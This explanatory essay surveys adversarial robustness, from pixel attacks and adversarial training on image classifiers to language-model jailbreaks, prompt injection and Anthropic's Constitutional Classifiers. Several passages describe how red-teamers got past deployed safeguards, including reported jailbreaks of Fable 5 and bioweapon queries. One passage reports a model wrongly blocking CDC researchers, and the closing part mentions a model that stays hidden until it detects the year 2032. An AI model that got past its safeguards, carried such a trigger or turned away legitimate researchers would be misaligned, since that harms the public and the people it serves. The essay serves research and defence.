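# Can deep learning be made robust to adversaries without a theory of why it fails?

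## What adversarial robustness means, and what a theory of it could be

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The subject developed around deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. A network that classifies nearly every ordinary photograph correctly can still misclassify a slightly altered copy that no person could tell from the original. Researchers have known this since 2013, but they still disagree about why it happens and whether engineers need to know why to stop it.

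In the best-known illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture, the network labelled the image "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

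### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found the effect a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took an image and a wrong label they had chosen, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. They got AlexNet, then a leading classifier, to label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The search succeeded on every network and image they tried.

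Random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The weakness therefore lies in particular directions that random noise would seldom hit. The same altered images also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on separate data, so it is hard to attribute the weakness to one unlucky training run. Between pairs of small digit classifiers, the rate at which errors carried over ranged from 2% to 87%.

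Security researchers came to the same problem separately, through spam filters and malware detectors, which have always faced people who want to get past them. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, that sort PDF files into harmless and malicious. They changed a malicious file step by step to lower its "malicious" score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. The limit on the attacker meant different things to different researchers from the start. Here it represented the attacker's effort rather than what the eye would miss, since nobody looks at a PDF's internal structure. The attack was also restricted to adding content, because an attacker cannot feasibly remove any from such a file.

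### The definition

An image is a list of numbers $x$ with a correct label $y$, and a classifier $f$ gives each possible label a score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, define a successful attack as a change $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta.$$

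An attack succeeds if the model gives its highest score to a wrong label and the change to the input, $\delta$, belongs to the perturbation set $\Delta$, the set of changes the attacker may make. Most work on images defines $\Delta$ by limiting the size of the change, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures size and $\varepsilon$ is the limit.

Most work measures the size of an attacker's change with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual test set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The limits are usually 8/255 for L-infinity, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of a colour value, and 0.5 for L2. An attacker under the L-infinity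 limit can move all 3,072 numbers by eight steps at once, an L2 distance of about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker under the L2 limit can move one number by half its range, or move every number by a little over two steps.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change in $\Delta$. It can be zero even when clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, is high. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

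Real attackers don't have to keep their pixel changes small. The rule is still useful as a test because changes this small should never alter the right answer, so a classifier that fails under them is plainly at fault. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the rule is a poor match for real threats but defend it as a necessary condition, since a model that cannot withstand these changes will almost certainly not withstand more realistic ones. A model that passes the test may still fail against real attackers.

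### How an attacker searches

The attacker uses the same tool as the trainer. Training computes the gradient, or slope, of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) with respect to the weights, and moves the weights downhill. An attacker holds the weights still, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels uphill. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

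$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains a slope for each number in the image, and the sign function keeps only whether that slope is up or down. An L-infinity limit allows each number to change by up to $\varepsilon$, regardless of how much the others change. If the loss were linear near the image, the most harmful permitted change would be to move every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, which is what the formula does. A single step made a network trained on handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though the limit in that test was large, at a quarter of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues took such successes as evidence that networks fail because they are too nearly linear.

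Real loss surfaces bend, and one large step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on the many-step version, projected gradient descent or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker starts at a random point inside the permitted region, computes the gradient there, and moves every number by a small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any number that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of its permitted range. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising, and can then start again from another random point. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The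 researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist that their search had missed.

### What a failed attack shows

That reservation matters for every robustness figure in the field. When an attack succeeds, the altered image is proof that the classifier is not robust there. When an attack fails, there may be no harmful change to find, or the search may have missed it. If a classifier still gets 60 of 100 test images right after an attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. That figure is an upper bound, which another attack may lower but can never raise.

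Checking every permitted change to an input would give a network's exact robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Certificates, which prove that a network's answer on a given input cannot change, give only a lower bound on robust accuracy, often well below the true value. Random trials can miss rare failures that an adversary would search for. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion times has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million random trials.

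In practice the field relies on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and a method that needs no gradients. The bound it gives can be tight. For the model at the top of the leaderboard when Croce and colleagues described it, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 66.58%, and the model's developers got 66.56% with an additional attack. The bound can also be very loose when a defence scrambles the gradients that most attacks follow.

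For this reason, evaluators assume that the attacker knows the defence. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, provided that, like keys, they are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets as a minimum that the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can query it. An attack built with such knowledge against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

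Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why it matters who commits first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, its inputs follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can build inputs around the finished model, and there is no fixed distribution to learn. Testing a defence only on old attacks in effect lets the defender move second, which is easier.

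### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and opponents in games

Image classifiers are the clearest case, but the same problem now arises in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else plants instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, diverting it from the user's task and perhaps getting it to send out private files. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, treat both as instances of the problem that image researchers had already been studying for a decade. By adapting their attacks, they broke most of the defences they tried. In each case, training has produced good behaviour on typical inputs, and an attacker with time and freedom to adapt is searching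 for inputs that make the model misbehave.

Attacks on language models lack a clear $\Delta$. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference from image attacks to the kind of failure at stake. The right label for a picture depends on the picture. Swapping a cat for a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, because the answer is correct, so the rules have to tie the attacker to a starting image. Instructions for a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no starting text to stay close to and may use any string. Yet some strings that technically succeed reveal nothing, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed in. Success is also hard to measure, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge,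 but it makes mistakes and has weaknesses of its own.

Searching for attacks is also harder with language models. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change it by small steps along a gradient, and skilled people still found better attacks than automated methods did. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run on an image classifier. Prompt injection looks a little more tractable, because one can check whether an unauthorised email was sent, though Rando and colleagues list defining success as a difficulty there too.

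Board games fail to fit in a different way, because the permitted actions and the winning conditions are clear but the meaning of robustness is not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and it played only legal moves. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. No computer can play Go perfectly, so every Go program must lose to something, and losing to a better player is no defect. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that their adversary was not simply a better player, and found that human amateurs could beat it, even though KataGo beats human professionals.

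Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, offer three definitions for such a setting. An agent could count as robust if it makes no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, if training an opponent that beats it takes a great deal of computing power, or if it can overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer before it moves. The second definition, which measures robustness by how much computation an attack needs, fits poorly with other work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects the idea that a defence has improved because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence can be broken at all with resources within ordinary reach. The two views are compatible if attacks need enough computation to be impractical, as in cryptography. Where a flawless player is impossible, the difficulty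 of finding a flaw may be the most useful remaining measure of robustness.

### Three things called theory

Whether robustness needs a theory depends on what "theory" means. In this field, the word has at least three meanings: a specification, a proof and an explanation.

A specification states what the attacker may do and what counts as a failure. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defence had settled on small pixel changes without asking which attackers would be limited to them. They set out a range of alternatives, from changes that nobody could detect, through changes that keep the content recognisable, to inputs with no restriction. For example, people who stream a boxing match illegally crop and re-film the picture to get past automatic copyright filters. Their viewers do not mind, so these attackers have no need to keep within a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel.

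A proof shows that a particular network or system cannot fail in a specified way. Without a specification, there is no statement to prove. The proof need not help explain why other networks fail.

An explanation is an account of why ordinary training produces vulnerable networks. In a recent one, Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images a standard network confidently calls "cat" fill almost all of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of any one class occupy about 20, so every picture lies close to something the network would call a cat. Such an explanation makes testable predictions, in this case that networks with smaller "cat" regions will be more robust. But it guarantees nothing about any particular network, and it may be correct without showing how to build a better one.

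Everyone in the dispute needs a specification of what the attacker may do, including those who say they can do without theory. The framework of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, defines the attacker precisely and derives a training method from that definition, but leaves open why a network trained without this method is fragile. The dispute is over whether engineers who have a specification can make a network robust by finding its failures and training them away, or must first understand where the failures come from. For language models, no such specification exists yet, so a defence that fails may have lacked a specification as much as an explanation.

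The question has four main answers. Some researchers expect to reduce the problem gradually without a theory, by developing stronger attacks and using adversarial training on the inputs those attacks find. Mądry and colleagues took this view when they wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". Others want an explanation first, because they expect each repair to fail against the next attack until researchers find the cause and remove it, which for Salvatore and colleagues means shrinking those oversized regions. A third group would rely instead on guarantees, either proofs about a network or safeguards in the system around it, that hold whether or not anyone understands the network's weakness. A fourth group believes that no method can achieve full robustness, and draws on mathematical results such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026),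 which concerns the standard family of image-recognition networks.

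## The case for attacking and repairing without a theory

### Engines before thermodynamics

Engineers have often built machines that worked long before anyone could explain them, and researchers who want to make networks robust by attack and repair can appeal to that history. Machine learning researchers argued about this publicly in December 2017, after Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht. His remark in the acceptance speech that "Machine learning has become alchemy," quoted in Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), started the quarrel. He meant that the field depends on tricks that work well in practice but that hardly anyone understands.

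In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that working technology usually comes before the theory that explains it. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. LeCun argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't take up a complicated one until it matters in practice. As a warning, he pointed out that machine learning had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would converge, even though they already worked.

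That warning applies to robustness. If researchers had to explain adversarial examples before defending against them, they would favour defences simple enough to analyse, which may not be the ones that work best.

The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested, since neither wanted engineers to wait for a theory. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods matter and fix immediate problems, and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let others follow. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, added that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments, and objected to an empiricism that had become "trying things until they work".

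The comparison with engines seems to hold, because the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long and confusing period of building and improving engines (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, objects that earlier engineers built on natural science they already understood, and gives dams as an example. That may be right about dams, but it is a poor fit for steam engines.

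I think the real trouble lies elsewhere.

The owner of a steam engine can tell at once whether a new design is better by weighing the coal it burns and measuring the water it pumps. LeCun's defence of neural networks relies on the same kind of measurement, since anyone can check a classifier's accuracy on fresh images. Robustness is harder to measure because a failed attack gives only an upper bound on it, and a stronger attack might succeed. Engines also don't face an adversary searching for the one load or temperature that will break them. Trial and error can improve whatever engineers can measure, so the history of engines supports attack and repair only to the extent that strong attacks make robustness measurable.

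### Ciphers that survive attack

Cryptography looks like a better precedent, because it has always had adversaries. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are unbreakable. People trust them because experts have publicly tried to break them for years and failed. Defenses for neural networks might earn trust in the same way.

Cryptographers, however, had a good deal of theory before they could trust such a record. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), written by a teacher of cryptography, likens cryptography to alchemy too, but only before the work of Claude Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who gave it its modern foundations. A modern cryptographer can specify exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. Image classifiers have such a specification, but language models do not.

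Mądry and colleagues drew on cryptography to define an attacker. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker has limited computing time but may use it in any way, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Mądry and colleagues instead considered attackers who use only gradients, because nearly all optimisation in machine learning works that way. This assumption is much less safe, as one of their own networks showed. They trained it to read handwritten digits under an L-infinity limit, then attacked it under an L2 limit. PGD found no successful changes even at a limit of 4.5, which is large enough to alter the digit a person would see. An attack that used no gradients showed that the network was far more fragile. Its first layer had learned to cut pixel values off at a threshold, which probably hid the gradients that PGD needed.

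Another difficulty is that companies replace their language models every few months, and much of the evidence about the old model does not apply to the new one. A cipher, by contrast, stays the same for decades, so each year of failed attacks adds to the evidence that it is secure.

### Adversarial training

The main method of repair is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered inputs made specially to defeat it. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a single formula:

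$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner part by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that makes the loss on image $x$ as large as possible. The trainer solves the outer part by finding weights $\theta$ that make this worst loss small on average over images and their labels. If the worst loss on an image is close to zero, no permitted change to it will fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

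In each training step on CIFAR-10, the trainer takes a small batch of photographs, picks a random starting point for each within the limit of 8/255, and runs PGD for seven steps of 2/255, holding the weights fixed. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered photographs and their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The search for a harmful change starts over when the same photograph comes up again, because the weights have changed. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the whole procedure takes roughly eight times as much as normal training.

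It isn't obvious that this last adjustment is the right one. The worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, so adjusting the weights also changes which $\delta$ is worst, and the update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies doing so. If the loss is smooth and there is a single worst change $\delta^*$, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

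The reason is that $\delta^*$ is already the attacker's best choice. A small change to the weights may shift that choice slightly, but near a maximum the shift adds almost nothing to the loss. To first order, the loss therefore changes only through the direct effect of the weights.

A classifier with one layer shows this exactly. Suppose it computes a score $w\cdot x$ and answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign. If the correct answer is $y$, the quantity $y\,w\cdot x$ is the margin by which the classifier is right. An attacker who can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ does most harm with $\delta^* = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which reduces the margin to

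$$y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to the weight $w_i$ is $y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Holding $\delta^*$ fixed and taking the slope of $y\,w\cdot(x+\delta^*)$ gives the same answer, because the worst change here depends only on the signs of the weights, and a small adjustment that leaves the signs alone doesn't change $\delta^*$. The slope also shows that, in training, a larger weight on a pixel helps only if that pixel contributes more than $\varepsilon$ towards the right answer.

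Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

The quality of the search mattered a great deal. A large CIFAR-10 network trained on images altered by the single-step attack FGSM got 95.1% of FGSM images right and none of those altered by PGD. It had adapted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. Training the same network with PGD gave 45.8% accuracy against a stronger, 20-step version of PGD, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

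The theory in this method concerns only the objective (the attacker, the loss and the gradient), not the patterns the network uses.

### What TRADES adds

The drop in clean accuracy raises the question of how much of it to accept. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method, TRADES, that lets the trainer choose. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it was wrong about the original, or it was right and some permitted change altered its answer. The total error under attack is therefore the ordinary error plus the share of images that only an attack makes it get wrong. TRADES gives each part its own term:

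$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the possible labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The other term penalises the network when a permitted change to an image shifts its probabilities, whatever the correct label is. The number $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy the trainer will give up for stability.

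On RobustBench, the public leaderboard, the TRADES model has 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same network design. The TRADES entry uses a slightly smaller perturbation limit (7.9/255), and its clean accuracy is about two points lower. TRADES has more theory behind its training objective than the earlier method, but neither has a theory of the network.

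### The record on CIFAR-10

The best quantitative evidence for this view comes from the leaderboard. Like TRADES, the table separates the images a model gets wrong without an attack from those it gets wrong only under attack. All the figures are for changes of up to 8/255, apart from the small exception for TRADES.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lost only under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
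| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 94.78% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84% |
| Leader in 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.67% |
| Leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |

The 2018 model has lost impressively little of its accuracy under attack. The original paper reported 45.8%, and the best attack on record has since lowered that by less than two points, while later attacks cut the accuracy of many rival defences to almost zero. Newer robust models have also regained most of the clean accuracy lost in early ones, and the leader in April 2026 nearly matched an ordinary network.

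Much of the improvement came from scale, and the leading model was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Its entry dated from 2024, and as of April 2026 the list had no entries from after that year. Either progress had slowed or researchers had stopped submitting.

Even AutoAttack, the standard test, can overstate a model's robustness. The second-place entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The leader's score has not changed, though that may partly depend on how hard people have tried to lower it.

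The comparison with ciphers looks strained here, since nobody would use a cipher that exposed one message in five. After years of work, the best model can still be made to misclassify about one image in five by changes that should not affect the answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Language models have no agreed perturbation set, so nobody can write down the inner maximisation, but a developer can still collect attacks and train on them. The strongest evidence that this works comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which left the main model unchanged and added two language models retrained to detect forbidden material. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as it is written and stops it if it seems to be turning harmful.

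The training data begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. In chemistry, for example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies for each category. Software translates and paraphrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model adds new attacks. The guards learn to separate forbidden material from permitted material, and their training includes many harmless conversations to limit false alarms. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new data.

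Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

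Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed by the target, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports did get substantial answers to more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues defend the target on the grounds that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They sketched a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row would be about 0.6%. Assuming independence favours their case, because a trick that works on one question may well work on similar ones. The argument also does not apply when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

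A later version was far more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the guarded model used 23.7% more computing power. The thousands of hours of human testing often quoted beside these figures were spent on the earlier version, which refused 44% of traffic, while the later version had faced only automated attacks.

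A public challenge in February 2025 partly closed that gap. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because participants had an automatic grader to show when they had succeeded, and the company didn't repair the guards during the challenge.

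### The 2026 successor

Further testing found more vulnerabilities, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The old system used separate classifiers for requests and replies, and the reply classifier had no access to the request. The new system replaces both with one "exchange classifier" that evaluates each reply in the context of the request. To save money, a cheaper classifier checks conversations first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

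In the final design, the screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmless opening can lead to a harmful or harmless ending, so an ordinary loss would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weighted the loss at each position $t$ in proportion to $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's smoothed harm score and $\tau$ is a constant. Positions with high scores count most, and harmless openings hardly count. The probe uses the model's internal workings without any theory of them, since it is only trained to predict labels from activations. It also makes different mistakes from the external classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone.

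The team measured each design by its "high-risk" jailbreaks, those that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Refusals of real traffic | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
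| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves computation. Anthropic reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that compares the final system with the figure published in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, compared with 0.050% for the final system.

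The evidence favours the final system, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But the one high-risk jailbreak found is very little data for estimating a rate. If the final system were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, treating attempts as independent. A footnote about the two-stage version gives another reason for caution. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for it, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

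### Deployed safeguards in 2026

That summer one narrow jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend a leading model. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, PBS reported. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more capable relative, Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

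Experts disagreed about how serious the failure was. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts were the kind meant to support defensive security work. In a separate case, Anthropic denied that examples from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, showed a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Without an agreed specification, people can look at the same output and disagree about whether the defence failed.

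The repair was quick. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic restored access on July 1. However, the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The 99% figure also applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it gives little indication of how well the filter will block the next one.

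Later in July, researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and obtained information about biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). This need not contradict Anthropic's tests, because obtaining some information is easier than getting detailed answers to eight hard questions. The same article reports that Claude made the opposite error during a hantavirus outbreak, when it blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency. Even if the average refusal rate is 0.05%, the rate can be much higher among the people who have most reason to ask about dangerous pathogens.

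### Raising the attacker's cost

Anthropic has argued, as Axios reported, that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", and so it has concentrated on making jailbreaks "either narrow ... or very expensive to produce". This is the most defensible goal for those who want to do without a theory, because they only have to show that finding an attack takes more effort than most attackers are able to make, rather than that no attack exists.

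An attack that gets past the guards may also make the model worse at its job. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on a model that normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Its score dropped to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who wants expert help therefore gets a less expert model, although the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find less damaging methods.

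The effort needed to find a jailbreak is harder to estimate. In tests of the older design, the people who found universal jailbreaks reported spending 27 hours each on average. The single high-risk jailbreak of the final system took 30 hours, but everyone who attacked that system spent a total of 1,736 hours to produce it. The total is the better guide for an attacker who can't tell in advance whether he will be among the few who succeed. A government or criminal group that can hire the best people may need closer to 30 hours.

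Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to work for it, because everyone else can copy it. Making jailbreaks hard to find therefore protects a model only if the developer learns of the attack and repairs the hole before it spreads. Anthropic plans for this by watching for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Hours of human work are also an unstable measure of how strong a defence is, because attackers can automate some of the work, as the outside experts who broke the two-stage version did. A defence that takes a skilled person a month to break may take far less of that person's time once software does most of the searching.

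## The case for explaining the weakness first

The evidence for attack and repair is always that people spent a certain number of hours trying to break a system and mostly failed. Researchers who want to start with an explanation doubt that any such record, however long, can justify confidence about inputs nobody has tried.

### The argument from untestable inputs

The argument for explaining the weakness first begins with the number of possible inputs. Under the usual limit of 8/255, an attacker can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to eight steps in either direction. That gives 17 choices for each number, including no change, and about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of the photograph. For text, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini supposes in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that a language model reads perhaps a thousand words,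 each drawn from about 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments). That would give roughly $10^{5000}$ possible prompts.

Testing can work even when there are too many cases to check. A pollster can learn how a hundred million people will vote by asking a thousand of them, as long as she picks them at random and only wants the average. An attacker, however, is looking for exceptions. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Stanislav Fort observes that in high-dimensional spaces, exceptions can be an extremely small share of the whole and still be very numerous. If one permitted picture in $10^{100}$ fooled a classifier, random testing would never find one, yet an attacker would have about $10^{3680}$ to choose from.

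*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) describes a small example of this. Justin Gilmer and others trained a network to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point in high-dimensional space lay on. It made no mistakes on 10 million random points, but the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes too long or too short, so it would misclassify some points on both spheres.

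Researchers therefore search for failures instead of waiting to find them by chance, but a search can fail for trivial reasons. Carlini tested a defence published at a leading security conference that had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When he ran the attack in the developers' code, accuracy rose to 100% on the images he used, although an attack is supposed to lower it. He changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

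Attackers also choose inputs unlike the ones in the tests. Jacob Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wants to predict dangerous behaviour from a model's internal workings. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), he points out that a failure too rare to show up in random tests can become much more likely when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally, and so would pass every test, until it detects that the year is 2032.

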